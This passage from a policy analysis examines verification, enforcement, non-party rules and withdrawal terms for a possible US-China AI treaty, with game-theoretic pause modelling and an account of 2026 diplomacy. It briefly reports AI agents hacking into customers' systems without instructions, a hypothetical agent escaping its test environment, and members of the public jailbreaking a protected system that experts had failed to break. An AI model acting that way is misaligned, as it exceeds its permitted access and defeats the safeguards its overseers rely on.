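All these development times assume that someone does the work, but in early 2025 Baker and colleagues found that most of the specific technical problems they listed were receiving little or no attention. One grant programme had provided $4.1 million in 2024 for research on secure monitoring hardware. By comparison, Baker and colleagues estimated that replacing four million H100 chips would cost $120 billion if the existing ones proved too insecure.

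Governments can make up for some of the missing verification technology by giving inspectors more access. For instance, an inspector who can read the code running on a chip has less need for a device that detects what the chip is doing. But governments often have good reasons to refuse that access.

### When inspection reveals too much

Arms races are expensive for both sides, yet rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, mainly blame the difficulty of monitoring, which has to reveal enough to assure the other side that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens that state's security. The Belfer Center's seminar summary, *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, explains that the information used to check an agreement can also expose other capabilities or military targets.

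A register of data centres would show a rival where to strike. Baker and colleagues think states could tolerate this risk, because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Models and algorithms are more sensitive, because anyone who copies them gets much of their value. A Chinese inspector who read the code at an American laboratory might learn enough to shorten the American lead. The leader therefore has more to fear from inspections of code, while the follower, if it is less able to retaliate, may have more to fear from the register.

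AI's many peaceful uses make compliance even harder to check. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that states want to restrain military competition over a technology without losing its civilian uses. An inspector in a commercial data centre might examine computers that serve hospitals and banks as well as a suspected military project.

Technology could ease the trade-off. A company could put its model in a secure computer that ran an agreed test and released only the result, such as "pass" or "fail". Nvidia and Huawei, among others, have built or announced chips with some such features, and the UK AI Security Institute has tried them in a pilot with Anthropic. But a determined government could probably defeat the current versions. For now, states would have to choose between intrusive inspections that could begin within a year and more private ones that might be several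 years away.

Compliance with a ratio is harder to check than compliance with a ban. Inspectors enforcing a ban on large training runs might only need to know whether each site is conducting one. To enforce a ratio, they need a full inventory of chips, including military ones, and would have to share the totals with the other side.

In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can create openings for arms control. States that had relied on informal understandings then tend to accept lightly monitored agreements, while states that had expected deception take a calculated risk on intensive verification. The United States and China seem closer to the second case, so they would probably need intensive verification.

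### A response window that shrinks during the pause

Even good inspectors need time to find a violation, and the other country needs time to respond. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled how much time they would have if a leader and a follower agreed to pause for 36 months. In the model, the follower begins six months behind, and both countries stop trying to make their AI more capable but continue their safety research and keep adding chips.

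A follower that breaks the agreement makes progress through its own research and by learning from the leader's past work. At first, learning from the leader accounts for 81% of its progress. As the follower catches up, it has less left to learn from the leader, so it slows down and needs 12 months to close its six-month lag. If the leader can restart immediately, it has a response window of those 12 months to discover the secret programme and act before the follower overtakes it.

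The window gets shorter even if both countries comply at first. Gan assumes that each country's compute doubles every six months, and that four times as much compute makes research twice as fast. A secret programme that starts later therefore has the same capability gap to close, but more compute to close it. The follower could catch up in 8.61 months after 12 months of compliance, and in 5.74 months after 24.

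To decide whether the treaty would hold, Gan gives each outcome a value. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply, before paying for monitoring, and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances without an answer from its rival gets 3.2. If inspectors discover it in time, the other country restarts, both are back in the race, and the violator gets 1.0. Complying is at least as good as cheating when:

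2.5 ≥ 3.2 × (1 − chance of detection) + 1.0 × chance of detection

The required chance of detection is about 32%. Three independent methods would be enough if each had a one-in-eight chance of finding the programme within the response window. Halving that window would double the monitoring needed. Each country gains 1.5 from the treaty compared with a race, so it will refuse monitoring that would more than cancel that gain.

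| Months into the pause | Response window | Cost of enough monitoring, to each country | Gain left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The gain disappears at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the burden of monitoring would outweigh the treaty's benefits for both countries.

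Halving the cost of monitoring would support cooperation through month 31.8, by which point the remaining pause would be too short for a secret programme to catch up before the scheduled restart. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never agree to the pause. If the leader needed two months to restart after learning of a violation, cooperation could be supported only through month 10.9, rather than month 18.9.

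The treaty could also require both countries to do the same amount of safety research, verified by inspectors. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, this requirement cuts the risk of catastrophe by about a third. Complying becomes more valuable, so each country is less tempted to cheat and is willing to pay more for monitoring. Cooperation can then be sustained through month 25.5.

These dates are illustrative, not forecasts. Gan chose the values of the outcomes and the cost of monitoring, and took the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. In the model, being overtaken during the pause also counts as a decisive loss. Yet in the same calibration, if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader did nothing for 36 months, the leader would still reach the most advanced level first after restarting. If only reaching that level first mattered,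 the follower would gain much less by cheating.

A 32% chance of detection is also low for a treaty meant to prevent catastrophe. A government that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of not being caught in time. Reducing that chance to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring. By Gan's figures, this would cost each country about 5.2 at the start of the pause, far more than the 1.5 it gains.

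The underlying problem depends less on the numbers. If compute keeps growing, a long pause needs faster detection at the end than at the beginning. Plan A's five-year pause would therefore need either monitoring that improved every year or a limit on new chips. In Gan's equations, a follower whose compute stopped growing would take as long to catch up in the last month as in the first. This is a strong argument for letting the Executive Council restrict chip production, as MIRI's draft does.

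### Similar rivals need more monitoring

Gan also finds that an agreement between similar countries is harder to maintain. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so inspectors would have to do about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The two countries could not sustain a pause at the standard monitoring cost, even at the start, but they could if monitoring cost half as much.

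The table shows the cases in between. The follower is always six months behind, but relies less on learning from the leader as its own compute increases. The compute figures follow from Gan's assumption about how compute speeds up research.

| Follower's compute, as a share of the leader's | Catch-up time at the start | Catch-up time at month 24 | Last supportable month |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2% | 12.0 months | 5.74 months | 18.9 |
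| About 7% | 9.1 months | 3.55 months | 8.0 |
| About 18% | 7.6 months | 2.60 months | 2.5 |
| About 50% | 6.0 months | 1.71 months | Never |
| 100% | 4.4 months | 1.22 months | Never |

The main example therefore assumes a follower with very little effective compute of its own. McGuire estimates that China's chip output is under 5% of the American total, which would put China between the first two rows. The invented follower, with 200 units to the leader's 1,000, would be close to the third row, where the agreement lasts less than three months.

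A common cap would make cheating easier if it were set above the follower's current holding, because the follower could then add compute. In Gan's model, the follower's catch-up time depends on its own compute, so this growth would shorten the response window. Cutting the leader from 1,000 units to 100 would not shorten the catch-up time, though it would leave the leader less compute with which to respond.

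If the two countries were also equal in capability, whoever cheated would take the lead at once. The window for cooperation would then depend on how large a lead was decisive. Gan finds that if a six-month lead were decisive, no agreement could hold at the standard cost of monitoring, but if a 12-month lead were needed, cooperation could last through month 12.4. A pause would therefore be easier for the United States and China to police while a substantial gap remained between them.

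But equal prospects in a race help. The main example assumes that each country would get half of the control at stake in a race. If the leader expected 55%, the follower would have less to gain from the treaty and more reason to cheat, and the last supportable date would fall to month 10.8. Conditions would be best if the follower had few chips but good prospects in a race. That combination is unlikely, because a country's prospects depend in large part on its chips.

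### Would equal rules restrain the United States more?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that a treaty with equal terms would restrain the United States more than China, because China would not enforce it at home. They consider meaningful verification "almost impossible against an adversary regime". They point out that the same model can write a legal brief and then help with a phishing campaign, without any change that an inspector could see.

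Dodge and Hochberg draw on two precedents. After the First World War, the other parties to the Treaty of Versailles knew that Germany was violating its limits but did not stop it. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union repeatedly broke arms agreements that American institutions obliged the United States to keep. Dodge and Hochberg would rather the United States denied China advanced chips and the tools for making them. They cite estimates that these controls have a half-life of five to ten years.

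The example of the versatile model is a good objection to a ban on uses, but inspectors enforcing a cap on training runs would look for large numbers of chips working together and would not need to know what a model was writing. The inspectors would also be foreign, and their access would not depend on Chinese courts once Beijing had admitted them. The Soviet Union was a closed society too, and it let American inspectors watch it destroy missiles under the INF Treaty.

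Dodge and Hochberg's alternative, denying China chips, has a similar weakness. The United States has to know where chips go, and Dodge and Hochberg themselves complain that chips get past the existing controls. Both denial and the treaty will fail if governments cannot track chips, but tracking that works could support either policy. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends using export enforcement to test methods that a later agreement might need.

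The example of Versailles supports a different conclusion. The other powers had detected Germany's violations, so more inspections would not have helped. They needed a penalty they were willing to impose.

Even so, Dodge and Hochberg are right that some methods would work better in an open society. An American engineer who suspected a violation could tell a newspaper or a member of Congress, but a Chinese engineer might be imprisoned for speaking out. Baker and colleagues suggest regular in-person meetings between employees and inspectors, anonymous reporting and financial rewards, but China would have to permit most of these. Foreign intelligence agencies need no permission, though they can be slow to uncover violations. The defector who exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme left 14 years after the treaty against such weapons took effect.

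Negotiators could respond by making the inspections unequal. Suppose leaks and news reports alone gave China a 20% chance of discovering a secret American project in time, but the United States only a 5% chance of discovering a Chinese one. To raise both chances to 32%, inspectors would need a 15% chance of finding the American project by themselves and a 28% chance of finding the Chinese one. Both governments would then have the same assurance, but China would have to accept much more intrusive inspections.

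China would probably call that discriminatory, and could reply that American military laboratories keep secrets well. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a joint paper by researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere, covers the possibilities and limits of cooperation between the two countries.

### Penalties that a violator would believe

The only penalty in Gan's model is that the other country restarts its own programme. This deters cheating only if the violator expects it to happen. With the values in the main example, the threat is believable, because the country that discovers the violation gets 1.0 from restarting and 0.6 from continuing to wait.

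The threat to restart the race can fail if racing is too dangerous. When Gan uses the risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would rather be overtaken than restart. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race less deadly. By month 10.4, monitoring has become too expensive, so the agreement can hold for only about four months. The severe danger that gives governments a strong reason to want a treaty can also make them unwilling to carry out the threat that enforces it.

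Restarting is a weaker threat from the follower as well. A leader with twenty times as many chips might not much fear the resulting race. The follower would need another way to hurt it, such as cutting off rare earth metals, while the leader could withhold chips or access to its models. Baker and colleagues also list sanctions, the withdrawal of security guarantees, and cyber or military attacks. All of these would also do some harm to the country that imposed them, so they would be most useful as threats that never had to be carried out.

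Many findings would be too ambiguous to justify such measures. If a data centre used more electricity than its declared work required, the cause might be a secret training run, a faulty meter or a badly written program. Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly severe responses. The other party could first ask for an explanation, then demand a focused investigation and closer monitoring of the site. If doubts remained, it could call for a temporary shutdown of the suspect chips or impose a partial penalty. A violator would find these smaller penalties more credible than a threat to restart the race over a single case of unexplained electricity use.

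Inspectors might also find a violation without knowing whether the government was behind it. Baker and colleagues propose requiring governments and cloud companies to report violations. Both could usually notice a violation before foreign inspectors did, so a government that stayed silent would look complicit. The requirement would burden China, with its dozens of developers, more than the United States.

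Somebody also has to decide whether a violation has occurred. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, mainly reports suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can both veto a response. Members of MIRI's Executive Council could also block decisions, since it would act only by consensus. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have no vetoes, but they have still been harder on Syria than on Russia.

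Technology might make it possible to penalise a country without a vote. Chips could be designed to stop working unless an international body renewed their licence every few weeks. But whoever controlled the licences could shut down a country's hospitals and banks along with its secret projects. Requiring several parties to approve each shutdown could prevent abuse, but if the accused country were one of them, it could again veto the penalty.

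## States that stay out, and parties that leave

Inspectors can enter only the countries that let them in. If the United States and China stopped training larger models, a state outside the treaty could continue and try to attract American and Chinese researchers and companies. Earlier treaties dealt with this problem by restricting trade with states that had not joined, known as non-parties. *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023), written for the negotiations on plastic pollution, explains that such rules encourage more states to ratify and stop outsiders from profiting while members bear the costs.

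### What outsiders could not buy

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may never supply non-parties with Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin (Rautenbach and Kumar, *Chemical Weapons Convention*). Since April 2000, three years after it took effect, the Convention has also banned members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-parties. One of these is thiodiglycol, which is used to dye textiles and to make mustard gas. Members may still sell non-parties Schedule 3 chemicals, such as those used in plastics and cosmetics, but the buyer's government must certify what the chemicals are for, who will use them, and that nobody will pass them on.

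These restrictions, which negotiators had meant for "rogue states", also put pressure on the United States. While the country was deciding whether to ratify, *Industry, business support CWC*, by the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention, cited an industry estimate that staying out would endanger $500 million to $600 million a year in trade. The United States ratified in April 1997, four days before the Convention took effect.

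Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan have still not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Egypt has long tied joining to the issue of Israel's nuclear weapons, and losing access to some chemicals has not persuaded it to join.

The Montreal Protocol restricted much more trade. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, parties had to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-parties from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. By May 1993, most parties also had to stop importing refrigerators, car air conditioners and other listed goods that contained CFCs from non-parties. The parties considered also banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs. They dropped the idea because detecting traces would have been very expensive or impossible for customs officers.

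South Korea, which joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992, shows how the threat of trade restrictions worked. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), it made 36% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used in 1989 and 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. But it had exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the restrictions threatened its access to American and European customers.

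Trade restrictions alone were not enough for India and China, which made clear that they would join only if they received adequate financial help. The OECD concluded that nobody could separate the effect of the restrictions from that of the Multilateral Fund. Once the fund brought in the two largest developing countries, the restrictions put more pressure on countries outside the treaty, because each new member left them with fewer countries to trade with.

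### Chips as leverage

The MIRI draft would do the same with chips. Members could normally sell AI chips to one another but not to non-parties. The draft is stricter about the machines that make chips, because AI chips last only a few years, while a factory can keep producing them for many. Even a sale of these machines between members would need the approval of the whole Executive Council. Scher and colleagues worry that a state might join, build a chip industry and then leave.

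Members would also need permission to sell non-parties any other chip made with 28-nanometre or finer technology. That would cover the processors in phones and laptops, so non-parties could lose access to much more than AI. They could still rent monitored AI chips in members' data centres, although the draft's commentary suggests that members could ban this too.

A few companies control the supply of AI chips. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues reported that Nvidia designed the vast majority of AI chips and that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, made around 90% of the most advanced processors for them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies, mainly South Korean, dominate production of the special memory that AI chips need. The United States and China therefore could not impose a complete embargo without help from the Netherlands,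 South Korea and Taiwan.

Taiwan is the most awkward case, because China would object to its signing as a state. The draft would therefore have Taiwan declare itself bound and admit inspectors without becoming a party. Taiwan already does this for nuclear material, through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

An embargo would work better against very large training runs than against small ones. Thirty-two H100s, which cost about $1 million in 2025, could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. Many non-parties would already own enough chips to exceed the treaty's limit without importing any. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP in a year would take about 32,000 chips, which would be much harder to smuggle.

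China's own chips could weaken the embargo. If China joined, a non-party that could not buy from Nvidia might turn to Huawei, so the embargo would depend on Beijing's enforcement as well as Washington's. China's cooperation would matter more if it could export more chips, and it could then ask for more in return.

If China stayed out, the embargo would amount to a stricter version of today's American export controls. It would hurt China at first, while Huawei remained far behind Nvidia, but it would give Chinese chipmakers a home market without foreign competitors. Once they could meet China's needs, a ban on chip sales would no longer give other countries leverage over China.

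China needs foreign customers, as South Korea did, so members could threaten its exports instead. But they could not easily limit the threat to goods connected with AI, because a customs officer who can find CFCs in a refrigerator cannot tell whether a forbidden AI model helped to design a car. Members would have to restrict ordinary trade, and many of them depend on Chinese goods.

### Equal for members, unequal for everyone else

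The MIRI draft treats states outside the treaty very differently from members. It denies outsiders chips, encourages members to look for dangerous AI projects in those countries, and permits protective actions, including air strikes, against those projects. An outsider would have agreed to none of this and would be free to retaliate.

Scher and colleagues justify this by the scale of the danger. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted with four nuclear-armed states outside it, but they argue that a ban on superintelligence could not survive a single exception. They compare the danger of one non-member building superintelligence to the danger of a mass nuclear exchange. Their draft bases the use of force on the United Nations Charter's right to self-defence, which they say may require pre-emptive action. Many international lawyers would reject that argument for a threat still years away.

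The other justification is that outsiders can escape these rules by joining. A member could own chips and make them under supervision, and the draft's commentary presents this as a reason to join. India would get better terms by joining than the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered it, but it would still have no seat on the Executive Council.

The Montreal Protocol lets its members trade normally with a non-party if they find that it fully complies with the limits and has submitted data to show it. The decisions listed with UNEP's *Decision IV/17C* show that members applied this rule to Colombia. An AI treaty could likewise let members sell chips to a non-party that kept to the training limit and admitted inspectors. India could then refuse to endorse the Council and still have its AI industry. This would give India less reason to join, but its compliance matters more than its membership for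 preventing a catastrophe.

### How members have left

Member states can also leave. Finke surveyed how the main arms-control and environmental treaties end and found none that sets criteria for ending the treaty as a whole. Some have a fixed term, and most let a state withdraw after giving notice. The table adds the Chemical Weapons Convention to those Finke surveyed.

| Treaty | Term | Notice needed to leave | Withdrawals |
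|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least until the end of 1936 | 2 years | Japan, which ended it for everyone |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, then unlimited | 3 months | North Korea (disputed) |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | 3 months | None |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | 6 months | United States |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first four years | None |
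| START I, on long-range nuclear weapons (1991) | 15 years | 6 months | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Unlimited | 90 days | None |
| New START, its successor (2010) | 10 years, extended by 5 | 3 months | None, but Russia suspended its participation |
| Paris Agreement on climate change (2015) | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first three years | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | 1 year | None |

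(Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its Article X says three.)

Most of the arms treaties allow a state to leave only if "extraordinary events" have endangered its "supreme interests". This is a weak restriction, because the state that wants to leave decides whether such events have happened.

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993, then suspended it one day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003 it blamed hostile American policy and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and declared that it was leaving at once, arguing that only one day of the old notice remained. Many governments, including that of the United States, never accepted this and consider North Korea still bound by the treaty. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, and the UN sanctions that followed did not make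 it give up its weapons.

The United States followed the rules when it left the ABM Treaty, which limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect six months later. He said the treaty prevented the United States from protecting itself against terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks", threats that came largely from outside the treaty. A future president could make the same argument for leaving an AI treaty if a non-party were building a powerful system.

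A state can also stop complying without leaving the treaty, and so without giving the advance notice that withdrawal requires. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, accusing the United States of violations.

### When would it be safe to relax the limit?

A treaty that restricts AI until it is safe needs some way to decide when that is. Finke calls the trigger for raising a compute cap a "relaxation condition" and proposes four tests for a good one:

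- Accuracy: it should be met only when the risks really have fallen, even if companies try to meet it artificially.
- Preservation of sovereignty: it should leave a state that changes its mind a plausible way out, or that state may simply cheat.
- Verifiability: everyone should be able to tell whether it has been met.
- Precedent: something similar should have worked in an earlier treaty.

The tests are in order of importance, assuming governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Finke grades seven candidates.

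| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the limit is permanent | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
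| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be agreed later | – | High | – | Medium |

A fixed end date for the limit is simple, but it is unrelated to the danger. Companies that expected the limit to lapse could spend the last year preparing for a much larger training run. A condition based on incidents is also unreliable, since the limit itself might be the reason there are few incidents. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause an incident on purpose.

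Progress in preparedness, which includes both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, scores highest on accuracy. A council of experts could judge it, but states might not accept the council's view of the risk. A precise technical test would be less open to dispute, but it could falsely reassure them. In a case Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system answer ten harmful questions, and none got it to answer all ten. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

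Finke therefore recommends deferring the choice. The limit would apply from the start, and a new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for relaxing it. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic damage to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. This approach is based on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed states to research and left limits to the Montreal Protocol two years later. Finke would set the limit first because AI develops much faster.

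The weakness is that an extension needs the parties' agreement. A state that wanted to resume the race could refuse both the conditions and the extension, and the limit would end. The race would then restart from a more dangerous point. If algorithms kept improving at the rate Ho and colleagues measured, the same amount of compute would be about 180 times as effective after five years. It would be safer for the limit to continue unless the parties agreed to relax it, though fewer states might sign such a treaty.

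### Where the four months come from

Finke would also let a state leave during the five years if it gave four months' notice and cited extraordinary events. This is meant for a case where a non-party that was far behind has acquired enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and has just begun to build a data centre for them. Members should be free to resume training before it can overtake them.

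Finke bases the notice period on the four-month record for building a frontier data centre, rather than the 12 months planned for a one-gigawatt site. If members had to wait a year, the outsider might be training its model while they were still bound by the treaty. Four months is fairly short by past standards, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements.

This calculation assumes a high limit, about as much of a current frontier training run as one American data centre could perform. It doesn't work for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Two thousand H100s could complete a run of that size in about six days, and an outsider could probably install them in an existing building within weeks. By the same reasoning, members would need to be able to leave almost immediately, which would make the treaty very fragile. Under a low limit, it would be better to watch outsiders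 closely and keep large numbers of chips away from them. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no non-party had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

The MIRI draft makes leaving much harder. It requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its larger clusters of AI chips and its chipmaking machines. After that, other states could still attack it if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say they have not readily found such strict measures in earlier treaties. They mention ways to enforce these measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips.

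Without such switches, it is hard to imagine either country complying. The hypothetical leader would have to give up ten million chips, worth about $310 billion, to exercise a right the treaty gave it. The Executive Council would also have to approve where the chips went, so if the United States or China withdrew, it could veto the arrangements for its own chips.

### Would the leader and the follower want the same exit?

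If a treaty caps training runs but leaves chips in place, the follower has more to fear from the leader's quick exit than the leader has from the follower's. As soon as the notice period ended, the hypothetical leader would regain its head start of nearly five days in a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. The follower could not acquire eight million more chips in four months to catch up. It would want a longer notice period to give it time to negotiate, find allies or threaten to cut off rare earth metals. The leader might prefer to be able to leave quickly, as the United States did when it wanted missile defences.

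If the treaty had instead reduced both countries to the same number of chips, the one able to rebuild faster would gain more from leaving. That is currently the United States, because Nvidia and TSMC could supply it. If China built a comparable industry during the treaty, the United States might then want the longer notice period.

The leader and the follower would probably also disagree about whether the treaty should have an expiry date. A state that dislikes the terms can use the date to demand better ones, as non-nuclear states could before they agreed to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. Under a common cap on chips, the leader gives up more and would probably want the treaty to expire. Under a fixed ratio, the follower would want an expiry date, especially if it expected to be stronger by then.

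One compromise would be to require a year's notice for an ordinary withdrawal, but only four months if inspectors confirmed that a non-party was building a data centre large enough to threaten the members. Both countries would be released on the same day. The leader would not have to wait a year while an outsider caught up, and the follower would have the inspectors' confirmation that the threat was real, rather than only the leader's word.

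## What the United States and China have accepted and refused so far

The United States and China have not negotiated any limits on AI, so they are not yet arguing about withdrawal clauses. Their presidents met three times in 2026. The two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. Neither has agreed to restrict what its AI systems can do, how much compute is used to train them, or how many chips it runs.

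### Talks and a warning channel

The two governments had tried talks once before, in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes China as treating the talks mainly as a way to steady the wider relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing security risks. This makes such talks a risky basis for a treaty. China suspended the climate talks in 2022 after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and it could do the same with talks on AI.

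According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the only concrete understanding on AI between the United States and China in mid-2026 was still the agreement their presidents reached in Lima in 2024 to keep nuclear weapons under human control. The Geneva channel had not continued after the change of administration in Washington.

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers aircraft, beef and rare earths but does not mention AI. The official announcement came from China's Foreign Ministry, which said on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes the US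 Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as counting the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements. He said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", a term that covers terrorists and criminal gangs.

The United States and China held a first round of talks on AI guardrails in September, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Just before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that month, Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported a proposal that each country notify the other of AI incidents threatening national security. On the day of the summit, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", adding that China agreed (quoted in full in Political Wire's *Trump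 Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Xi, however, spoke that day of a shared responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control" (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026).

Both governments then published what they had agreed. The seventh item in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), establishes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House announced the same two things as a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", and said both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term for AI. The Chinese list does not mention that agreement and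 uses "AI" throughout.

The term "super intelligence" (SI) could cause trouble in a treaty because the White House uses it to mean AI in general, while the treaty drafts use it much more narrowly. Under the White House's definition, a clause prohibiting SI would outlaw even spam filters. It is also unclear whether Trump means the systems that the drafts would prohibit when he says that he and Xi discussed SI.

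By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into customers' systems without instructions. If such an agent broke into a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing might mistake the accident for an American attack, and a quick message from Washington through the incident channel could calm them. But Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to disclose. An American official would not know, for example, whether to report an agent that escaped its test environment but never left the company's own network. Reporting it would also reveal to China how capable the agent was.

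On 29 September, three days after the two governments published their lists, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because doing so would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese companies. "We're leading now over China and everyone else," he said, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

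The presidents met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the United States, government testing of this kind is voluntary. Under an executive order from June, the government asks developers to submit certain models for review up to 30 days before they share them with trusted partners.

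After the meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). BigGo Finance collects news from other outlets, and its quotations may have been translated out of English and back, so a drafter should not rely on the exact wording.

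The Chinese accounts give less detail. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention guardrails. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), a longer account in Chinese, adds only that Trump proposed more cooperation on farm goods, energy and "super intelligence". On the same day, Trump told the assembled leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). He may see no contradiction, since an understanding between two presidents is not a global rule. But the guardrails are undefined, so it is hard to see what they would prevent.

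The clearest substantive claim came from Bessent the next day, in an interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", but later in the interview he described the agreement as covering any "major military operation". A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would break the first version but could be allowed under the second. Neither Chinese account mentions military AI, and Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

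| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks on AI's risks and benefits | Agreed | Agreed |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| Exchange of methods for testing models | Expected by Bessent before Shenzhen | Not mentioned |
| Humans in military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent | Not mentioned |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Agreed, according to Trump, but undefined | Not mentioned |
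| Limits on capabilities, training or chips | Trump opposes rules that would hold AI back | No specific limit proposed |

Only the first two rows appear in both governments' published lists. Both rows are commitments to communicate, so a government could honour them fully while training any system it liked.

The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They will have much to discuss besides AI, since their tariff truce expires on 10 January. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group, who thinks farm trade is much easier to settle than AI or chips.

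### What each government means by equality

Both governments say they want a relationship based on "reciprocity". Their joint formula was "fairness and reciprocity" in May and "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" by September. The Chinese word for reciprocity, *duìděng*, also means being on an equal footing. But on AI, the two governments apply the idea to different things.

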